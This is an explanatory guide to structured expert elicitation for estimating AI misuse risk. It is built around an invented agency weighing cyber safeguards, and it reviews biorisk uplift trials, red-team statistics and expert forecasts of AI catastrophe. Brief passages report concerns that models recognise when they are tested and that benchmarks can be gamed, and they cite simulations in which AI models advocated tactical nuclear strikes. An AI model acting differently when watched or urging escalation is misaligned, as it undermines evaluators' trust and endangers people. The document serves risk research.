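# When to use structured expert judgement: sparse evidence, rare events and time-sensitive decisions about AI risk

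## What structured expert judgement is

Structured expert judgement is a documented procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and their uncertainty from several experts, then combining them. Regulators, engineers and scientists use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has been able to measure, such as the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets or the chance of a severe reactor accident. Practitioners use the term "elicitation" for drawing an estimate from an expert. The method is about seventy years old, and since 2025 researchers have begun to use it for risks from artificial intelligence.

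In this invented example, a national agency has eight weeks to decide whether a new AI model needs extra safeguards against criminal cyber misuse. The safeguards, identity checks on some users and closer monitoring of requests, would cost money and slow down the security professionals who use such models for defence. The agency has the model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), a report from a red team (specialists who probed the model for dangerous behaviour), and last year's crime statistics. The model solved 70% of the benchmark's tasks.

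The agency needs to know how likely a moderately skilled criminal group is to carry out a damaging attack within a year, both with and without access to the model. The chance without the model is the baseline, and the increase that access brings is the uplift. The agency will let the release go ahead as planned if access raises the chance from 10% to 11%, but will require the safeguards if access raises it to 30%.

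The three documents give neither probability, and a share of tasks solved cannot be converted by arithmetic into a rate of successful crimes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks are most useful as signs that a capability exists and are poor measures of how likely or how harmful its use would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores only as inputs to a risk estimate, because the scores leave out how attackers behave and whom they target. Yet the agency will act on some estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down. A director who waives the safeguards, for example, has in effect judged the uplift to be small.

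### How it differs from other ways of asking

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) sets five minimum requirements: an unambiguous question, a formal protocol, a body of evidence that all the experts receive, a formal step that turns each judgement into probabilities, and a quantitative result. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), who call informal methods "simply unscientific" in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, also ask for more than one expert, no unstructured round-table discussion, and questions whose answers could be checked, at least in principle.

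The agency has no good way to choose a single respected specialist to consult, although asking only one would be less work. Hanea and her co-authors cite research in which neither credentials nor peer recommendations predicted who would judge uncertain facts well. One specialist's answer also wouldn't show how far equally qualified people disagree.

A committee brings in more people but creates new problems. Dalkey (1969) observed in *The Delphi Method* that groups tend to follow whoever talks the most, and that how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Committees also tend to produce agreed wording, and people interpret words like "likely" and "rare" very differently.

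Opinion polls can also produce numerical estimates of AI risk. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 replies to one version of the question. The mean is more than three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates, but a poll gives the other respondents no chance to hear that minority's arguments and reconsider. An elicitation also selects participants with a different aim from a poll. EPA's task force wanted an elicitation to cover the range of credible scientific judgement, however common or rare each view might be, which makes the choice of experts critical.

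In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and observers read the price as a probability. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the IDEA protocol, described below, performed well against such markets in early studies. A market would be difficult for the agency to use because somebody has to establish what happened before anyone can pay the winners, and records of security incidents seldom show whether an AI model contributed. A price also comes without reasons, and the agency will have to defend its decision.

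### How to read an expert's numbers

A probability can be a relative frequency, as when 20 of every 100 groups that attempt a certain attack succeed. It can also be a degree of belief, which is the natural reading for an event that will happen once or not at all. An expert who gives a 20% chance that criminals will use a particular model in a major attack before the end of next year is about as confident of it as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of 20 red and 80 white balls.

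When experts estimate a quantity, they give an uncertainty interval. For example, a panel member might estimate that between 20 and 90 criminal groups will try to misuse the model in its first year, with a best guess of 40, and be 80% sure that the true number is in that range. The range from 20 to 90 is then an 80% interval.

Experts are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the example of an expert who provides ten intervals and is 70% sure that each contains the true value. If the expert is well calibrated, about seven of the intervals should contain it. If only three do, the expert is badly overconfident. A single answer isn't enough to judge calibration, so some protocols test experts on a series of questions.

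Good calibration is of little use unless the forecasts are also informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who gives 80% on two days a week and 10% on the other five, and whose figures also match the outcomes, is more informative. Intervals are more informative when they are narrower. A panel member who estimates the uplift at between 0 and 90 percentage points is almost certainly right, but the range is too wide to help the agency.

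### Who does what

Hanea and colleagues distinguish four roles. The decision-maker identifies the need for the analysis. The analyst designs the elicitation and works out the results. The facilitator manages the experts and runs any discussion. The experts fill the fourth role. At least one helps to write the questions but does not answer them, and the rest form the panel that answers them. One person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the facilitator should preferably have no stake in the outcome.

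In the invented case, the agency's deputy director is the decision-maker. A staff statistician acts as analyst, and the agency hires an outside facilitator. The panel has eight members, including incident responders, police investigators and professional AI model testers. They estimate the baseline and the uplift but do not vote on the safeguards, because how much risk the public should bear, and at what cost, is a value judgement for the deputy director.

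### Four protocols

In the **Delphi method**, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and answer again, for two or more rounds. They never debate directly. In Dalkey's version, the group's answer is a statistic, such as the median of the last round. Some later versions continue until the answers reach a set level of agreement.

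Roger Cooke's **Classical Model** tests each expert with calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The combined estimate gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and informative on these questions. The experts do not see one another's answers or revise their own.

In **SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts estimate alone and then meet with a facilitator to agree on one probability distribution, which describes how likely the possible values are. If they cannot agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would sum up the group's views.

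**IDEA** stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts study the questions and give private estimates, discuss their differences, and then privately estimate again. The discussion lets them clear up misread questions and share evidence, with no pressure to agree. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares these protocols for use in healthcare. The main differences are as follows.

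| Protocol | Private first round | Discussion | Second private round | Form of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | No; written summaries between rounds | Yes, sometimes several | Median or mean, or rounds until the answers agree |
| Classical Model | Yes | No exchange of estimates | No | Average weighted by performance on calibration questions |
| SHELF | Yes | Yes, with a facilitator | No; the group works on a joint answer | One distribution agreed by the group |
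| IDEA | Yes | Yes, with a facilitator | Yes | Average with equal or performance-based weights |

In all four methods, experts first answer privately, so that group pressure doesn't influence their initial answers. There is little evidence for choosing between the methods. In 2021, Hanea and her co-authors knew of no experiment large enough to compare them properly. The choice therefore depends heavily on practical matters, such as whether the experts can meet and whether good calibration questions exist.

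### From atomic bombs to AI

The Delphi method came out of Cold War planning at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey dates the central idea, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, to 1953. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described their questionnaires in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The method spread quickly in the 1960s, mostly among companies trying to forecast technology, but it had critics at RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*,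 Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaire techniques.

Nuclear engineers faced a related problem when they had to estimate the probability of accidents too rare to judge from past cases. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, split such accidents into smaller failures. Its analysts drew fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first fault through the success or failure of each safety system. They then estimated a probability for each part and calculated the total. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of these techniques to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system, and take it as a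 model for AI.

Some nuclear plant parts had no failure record, so somebody had to estimate how likely they were to fail. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Expert panels estimated many of the study's uncertain quantities through formal elicitation. Cooke set out the Classical Model a year later. Structured protocols have since become standard in high-stakes fields, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of expert panels.

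*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) is the closest real parallel to the agency's problem. Researchers used IDEA with cybersecurity experts to estimate one step in a cyber risk model, the probability that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware. They showed the experts the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on a cybersecurity benchmark, asked how likely the group would be to succeed with access to that model, and repeated the question with harder tasks. The experts' estimates provide a rough way to convert benchmark performance into a probability of criminal success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to every quantity in a risk model and cites the nuclear industry as its precedent.

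The largest recent exercise covered much broader questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if organisations and governments added no AI-specific protections. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. These figures can help a government decide which risks to look at first, but they cannot settle the agency's question, which concerns one model and one kind of crime. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies.

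### A description of knowledge, with no new data

Even a careful elicitation only describes what experts already know and how unsure they are. It involves no new experiments or observations, so it can show how large an uncertainty is but can't reduce it. If all eight members of the agency's panel have read the same red-team report, the agency still has evidence from only one red-team report. EPA's task force calls the result of an elicitation a snapshot and expects the judgements to change when new evidence arrives.

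In 2003 the American Bar Association warned US regulators that probabilities drawn from experts risk creating a "false sense of precision" where the underlying science is too uncertain. A wide interval with written reasons gives some protection against this, provided the decision-maker sees them as well as the best guess. The agency should also record the panel's estimate as judgement and keep it separate from the benchmark score, which is a measurement.

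Elicitation depends on data in another way. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no evaluations or past incidents to work from. Hanea and her co-authors would use expert judgement only where other data are insufficient or inappropriate and the chances of collecting more are limited. So before it convenes a panel, the agency has to find out what it can learn from its tests and whether eight weeks is enough time for a better one.

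## What direct tests leave unanswered

Nuclear regulators had to decide long ago when a panel of experts may stand in for a measurement. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, issued guidance about a proposed underground store for highly radioactive waste. The Department of Energy would have to show that the store would stay safe for thousands of years, and no test programme could run that long. The guidance, NUREG-1563, told the department to consider a formal elicitation if one or more of four conditions held:

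- Nobody could reasonably obtain the data, or the analysis was impractical.
- The uncertainties were large and mattered to the safety case.
- More than one theory of how the system worked fitted the available data.
- Somebody had to judge whether simplifying assumptions were cautious enough.

EPA's task force repeated the four conditions in its white paper. Meeting one is enough, and large uncertainty is on the list, so almost any question about AI risk qualifies. Elsewhere in NUREG-1563, NRC sets a stricter limit: it does not accept elicitation as a substitute for adequate data that the applicant has or could reasonably get. Hanea and colleagues apply the same rule, saying that organisers should work out what data would answer the question and look for existing sources before they approach any experts.

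NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), written for its own staff, is more recent and stricter. It calls for three conditions to be met together: a decision or model needs the input, the available information is sparse or uncertain, and the benefit justifies the time and money. It also tells reviewers who find weak evidence in a licence application to request more information rather than fill the gap with their own judgement. The agency in the invented case could likewise start by asking the model's developer for more information, because the developer may have test results that it hasn't handed over.

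Granger Morgan, co-author of the textbook *Uncertainty*, has warned against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. EPA's figures support his warning. Its task force estimated that a full elicitation would cost $250,000 to $2 million and take eight months to two years, compared with about $25,000 and one to four months for a written peer review. An agency with eight weeks would have time only for a much lighter version, and the task force expected most shortcuts to weaken the controls on bias.

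### Four kinds of test

Direct evidence about how dangerous an AI model is comes mainly from benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies (trials that compare people with and without access to the model) and records of past incidents. None of these gives a probability of harm on its own.

| Source | What it measures | What it costs | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Share of a fixed set of tasks that the model solves | Little per run, once specialists have written the tasks | Whether success on the tasks carries over to real people attacking defended targets |
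| Red-teaming | Whether skilled testers can get dangerous help from the model, and how | Weeks of scarce specialists' time | How many criminals would find the same route, and what it adds to the help they already have |
| Uplift study | Difference in success between people with and without the model | Participants, equipment, supervision and months of planning | Whether volunteers resemble criminals, and how often anyone would attempt the crime |
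| Incident records | Attacks that somebody noticed and reported | Little to read, but years to accumulate | How many attacks went unreported, whether AI contributed, and whether next year will resemble last year |

The difference between benchmark scores and real outcomes is easiest to see in biology, where researchers have run both a benchmark and a large trial. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research groups SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model troubleshoots complex laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

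Soon afterwards Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, tested whether such models help beginners in a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and gave them laboratory materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks to complete three core tasks in growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use several AI models from summer 2025, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. All three tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, five people in the internet-only group and four in the AI group completed all three tasks, which is too few to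 rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Nobody would have predicted the trial's result from the benchmark scores alone, because a written test of the model doesn't measure whether a novice can describe the problem correctly, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. The trial came closer to the harm because it measured people. But its participants were not trying to hurt anyone and didn't have to find their own materials, and its result applies only to the models of one summer.

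A trial result is also a long way from a probability of harm. Parry and her co-authors, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 77 forecasters and experts how different results from a future trial would affect the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimated risk rose only about fourfold for a tenfold rise in the success rate, presumably because an outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause one, the materials and considerable luck.

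Benchmarks have their own problems. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on worried that models can recognise when someone is testing them, that developers can game the tests, and that the best models are close to the maximum score on many of them. So the agency can't be sure that its 70% measures the model's ability on such tasks, let alone the ability of a criminal using the model.

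Red-teaming is good at showing that something is possible. If the agency's testers got the model to plan a working intrusion, then at least one route to dangerous help exists, whatever the model's average benchmark score. A report that finds no such route is weaker evidence that none exists, because criminals outnumber the testers and have more time. The agency can't learn from either result how often criminals would get such help. The testers are also specialists who know what to ask for, so their results are a poor guide to what the moderately skilled group that the agency is worried about could do.

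Incident records, by contrast, concern real criminals and victims, but they lack detail. Jackson and colleagues point out that software vulnerability databases typically don't record a contribution from AI even when other sources confirm it, and that estimates of the damage from one incident vary widely between sources. The baseline is also disappearing, because as criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, fewer attacks will show what they could have done without it. Jackson and her co-authors expect that researchers may then have to recruit participants for trials to estimate uplift at all.

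### Which quantities to test and which to elicit

The published conditions can be arranged as four questions. The agency should ask them about each unknown quantity separately, because a decision about safeguards usually depends on several unknowns, and some may be measurable when others are not.

1. Can anyone measure the quantity ethically, in realistic conditions and in the time available? If so, a test is the better choice. Imperfect data count too. EPA's task force wanted analysts to try adjusting data from a different population, or using statistical methods designed for fewer than 20 data points, before they turned to a panel.
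2. Would a different answer change the decision? If not, neither a test nor a panel is worth paying for, so the agency should settle this question before it commissions either.
3. Does anyone know enough to make an informed estimate? If not, a panel will still produce numbers, but they will have little behind them.
4. Is the disagreement about facts? If it is about how large a rise in risk to accept, it belongs with the deputy director and not with the panel.

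The first question is how the model affects a moderately skilled person's chance of breaking into a company network. The agency can measure this without a real victim by asking volunteers to attack a simulated network, known as a cyber range. Jackson and colleagues regard the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as a step towards realistic conditions. The agency should run a trial, because the case for safeguards is much weaker if the model doesn't help.

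The agency shouldn't expect a precise result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recruits 60 junior security testers and gives half of them the model. Nine of the 30 without the model break in, and 15 of the 30 with it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +44 points. A larger trial would narrow the range but might not fit into eight weeks.

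The agency's decision depends most on the second quantity, the probability that a moderately skilled criminal group with access to the model carries out a damaging attack within a year. No ethical experiment can measure it, because the agency would have to give the model to criminals and see whether they harmed anyone. Police investigators and incident responders know how such groups choose targets, how often their attempts fail and what stops them, and any dispute among them would be about facts. The agency should ask the panel to estimate this probability and give them the results of the trial.

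The third is the share of the world's cybercrime losses that will be traceable to this model ten years from now. A minister might well ask for this figure, but it fails on all of the first three questions: nobody can measure it today, the agency can revise the safeguards long before then, and experts have no basis for an estimate so far ahead, when other models will probably have replaced this one. The agency should neither test for it nor ask experts to estimate it.

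### The 2025 study of biological risk

In a large study of AI and biological weapons, one panel answered both questions that need judgement and questions that a test can settle. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) drew on a panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

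Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a particular capability. These second estimates are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event assuming that another has occurred. Participants also estimated how far protective measures would reduce the risk if AI had enabled many non-experts to make live influenza virus.

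| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The estimates are most useful for comparing policies. In the influenza scenario, safeguards and screening together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, and that conclusion might hold even if every figure in the table were too high or too low. No benchmark or trial could have provided this comparison, because it depends on how would-be attackers, AI companies and DNA suppliers would behave.

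The experts' median estimate of risk was slightly higher for a good score on a written test than for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza, although the second sounds far more dangerous. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the estimates came from separate questions and medians don't show what any one expert thought. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that many other dangerous abilities would have arrived with it.

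Participants also forecast when AI would reach each capability. Most expected no model to match the top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio and settled the question within months by comparing AI models with five teams of virologists on the test. It found that o3 already matched the best team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants had expected.

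Taken literally, the study's estimate of the risk is now 1.5%, because its condition has been met. The later survey by Parry and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that figure. Its respondents answered after o3's result was public and considered a slightly broader event, yet their median for 2028 was 0.3%. This is only a loose comparison, because the respondents were different people, but the condition seems to have been met without the wider change that the first panel had associated with it.

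Estimates that start from what people can do have been more consistent between panels. The first panel gave 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the later one gave 1.3% if half the novices in a trial succeeded at the core tasks. Two surveys from one institute are weak evidence, and both panels could be wrong even though they agree. Still, the agency would do well to ask its panel what criminals could accomplish with the model, and to leave measuring the model's capabilities to the testers.

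### Experts with little to reason from

Experts do badly when they have no relevant cases to learn from, and the trial at Active Site was an unusual chance to observe this. Parry and her co-authors asked their respondents to predict the trial's results before they were known.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
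| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the ranking may not hold in another study. Even so, the virologists' error was strikingly large, as they expected nearly a third of the novices to succeed without any AI.

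A likely explanation is that virologists know how their trained students perform but have seldom watched a beginner work alone with a search engine. People who lack relevant cases tend to reason from the most similar ones they know. Before this trial, virologists also had little chance to discover that their idea of a novice was wrong, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next morning whether it rained. Superforecasters, who knew less about cells and viruses, may have done better because they started from the low success rates typical of difficult tasks.

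Good theory can sometimes make up for missing data. EPA's task force cites a 1974 elicitation on the possible microbial effects of a landing on Mars, a subject with no history. The task force thought the elicitation may have succeeded because it was a technical exercise in which few outsiders had a stake. Where both data and theory are thin, as they are for much of AI risk, the task force suggested having experts rank scenarios instead of assigning exact probabilities. The agency is better off because its panel can study case files from decades of criminal network break-ins.

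### The objection that elicitation covers for weak tests

Jackson and colleagues object that elicitation is increasingly used for AI risk partly to compensate for poor evaluations. Existing tests were mostly built to compare models in controlled conditions. They don't produce the quantities that a risk estimate requires, so analysts ask experts for them, and the uncertainty moves from the test to the experts' opinions. A developer that can satisfy a regulator with a panel's estimate also has less reason to pay for a trial.

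The nuclear waste programme had the same problem. In 1989, NRC staff questioned whether the Department of Energy would rely too heavily on expert judgement for information its licence application would need. The two sides had still not resolved this when NUREG-1563 came out seven years later.

The usual reply is that better tests would need interpretation too. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the observation that a worrying test result doesn't show how much the overall risk has risen. It tries to convert capability test results into risk estimates using historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable past events. Active Site ran a randomised trial, the most reliable way to establish cause and effect, and still asked for a survey of experts to work out what the result meant for the risk of an outbreak. Without a panel, one of the agency's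 officials would have to interpret the results alone.

The reply is right about the second quantity in the agency's case, the yearly chance of a damaging attack, which will require judgement however good the tests become. But it does not justify asking experts to estimate something a test could settle, such as the benchmark score that the 2025 panel forecast. To distinguish the two cases, the agency can list every quantity it takes from the panel, name the test that would replace each estimate, and explain why nobody has run it. If the reason is always cost, Jackson and her co-authors have a point.

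Panels can also help improve the tests. Active Site asked for forecasts in advance partly to record how much different results would change people's estimates of biological risk. When the results arrived, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change after such a surprising result suggests that most respondents' estimates depended mainly on other things. Before paying for a trial with 60 volunteers, the agency could ask its own panel members which results would change their estimates, and by how much.

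## Rare and unprecedented events

The hypothetical cyber-range trial could give the agency a usable answer because success was common, with 24 of the 60 volunteers breaking in. Tests help far less with an outcome that happens once in a thousand attempts, because testers will usually not see it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a red team tries 200 times to get past the model's refusals, and the refusals hold every time. The true failure rate may be zero, or merely low enough for 200 clean attempts in a row to be unsurprising. If each attempt has the same probability p of breaking through, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot reject solves the equation

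(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, which for the red team is 3/200, or 1.5%. If criminals made 10,000 similar attempts in a year, about 150 would succeed at that rate.

The team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

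The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Criminals drop the approaches that fail and share the ones that work, so their success rate won't stay at the level the testers measured. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes simulated wars in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The simulations were modelled on the two-sided rivalry of about 1958 to 1962. Analysts don't know how well that matches today's crises, or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice. Running more simulations would make the 95% figure more precise without answering either question.

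For a catastrophe that could happen at most once, each year can be treated as a trial. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since then no AI system has killed a tenth of humanity. By the exact formula, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability as high as 53%. Hardly anyone believes that the risk is that high, but they can't base that belief on the record. The years also aren't equivalent trials, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022.

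### What experts can reason from

Large cyberattacks are rare, but past ones are on record. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's median forecast for losses in 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can check the starting figure for such a forecast and debate the projected growth. The agency's panel could likewise count last year's damaging attacks, then adjust for what the new model changes.

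Extinction caused by AI offers no such starting point. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, brought together evidence from several disciplines on when expert estimates of major accidents are valid. They describe three advantages that an expert might have over other people:

- private information, such as an investigator's knowledge of unpublished case files;
- an understanding of causes, like that of an engineer who can calculate whether a bridge will hold;
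- general skill at forecasting, which superforecasters have.

Private information and forecasting skill help when the past is a good guide to the future. Experts can also apply their understanding of causes to new situations, as long as their account of those causes is right. Every kind of expertise is weakest when there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms".

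Direct evidence for this conclusion is thin. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies that compared experts with lay people, but none measured whether the experts' estimates were accurate. Their case rests mostly on an explanation of where expertise could come from, which is still a useful guide for the agency. Its panel knows criminal break-ins from experience, and they are local and well understood. Estimating the risk of extinction would require predicting what goals future AI systems will have, what they will control and how governments will respond. The panel would lose most of its advantage over other educated people there.

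### How people handle small probabilities

People struggle to estimate small probabilities, even when they know the subject, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. For example, alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning (a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

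| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The respondents almost certainly didn't hold both beliefs. Most of them probably had no firm number in mind and based their answers on the scale they were given. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, while giving examples as low as 1 in 10 million makes very low probabilities seem like normal answers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

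A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate several hundredfold.

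Specialists also have trouble with the formats used to elicit probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to estimate several thousand probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. They marked their answers on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space the marks for neatness. Such a line also has almost no room for rare events, since on a 10-centimetre line 1 in 1,000 lies a tenth of a millimetre from the end. Asking the experts to picture 100 patients of a particular kind didn't help, because the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands and they couldn't imagine that many. Comparing the event with a lottery took too long, and some of the lotteries described situations that were unethical or hard to imagine.

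Readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). The paper recommends using a common denominator and more than one format. The agency could therefore ask for and report rare outcomes as, say, "3 in 10,000 (0.03%)", with familiar risks marked along the whole scale.

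### Why expert panels differ seventyfold

Three groups of experts have estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, and their results look irreconcilable. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and is now mainly of historical interest. Its 169 participants worked in teams and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so for distant years the institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the medians in the first two rows below. The LEAP figures date from May and June 2026 and appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), along with forecasts it obtained from four AI models. The last row comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT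 and the University of Queensland.

| Panel | What counts as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
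| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | not asked | not asked |

The Delphi study's highest figure for 2030 is about 70 times LEAP's, and 18 of the Delphi study's 24 risks reached at least 10%. Much of the gap could come from the definitions, because LEAP's members gave a far higher figure for a smaller disaster. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%. Assuming such an event happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 15%, about 50 times the panel's estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. The comparison is rough because a product of medians is not anyone's forecast, but the same experts gave all these estimates.

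The Delphi definition was broad in other ways. The severity table published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, also counts a total surveillance state, authoritarian lock-in and a global breakdown of trust as catastrophic. Experts had to rate severity by the highest level that any type of harm reached. The question covered harm over five years, and some experts may have added up the losses from many small incidents. At the FBI's 2025 rate, losses from cyber-enabled crime in the United States alone would total about $105 billion over five years, though AI would account for only part of that.

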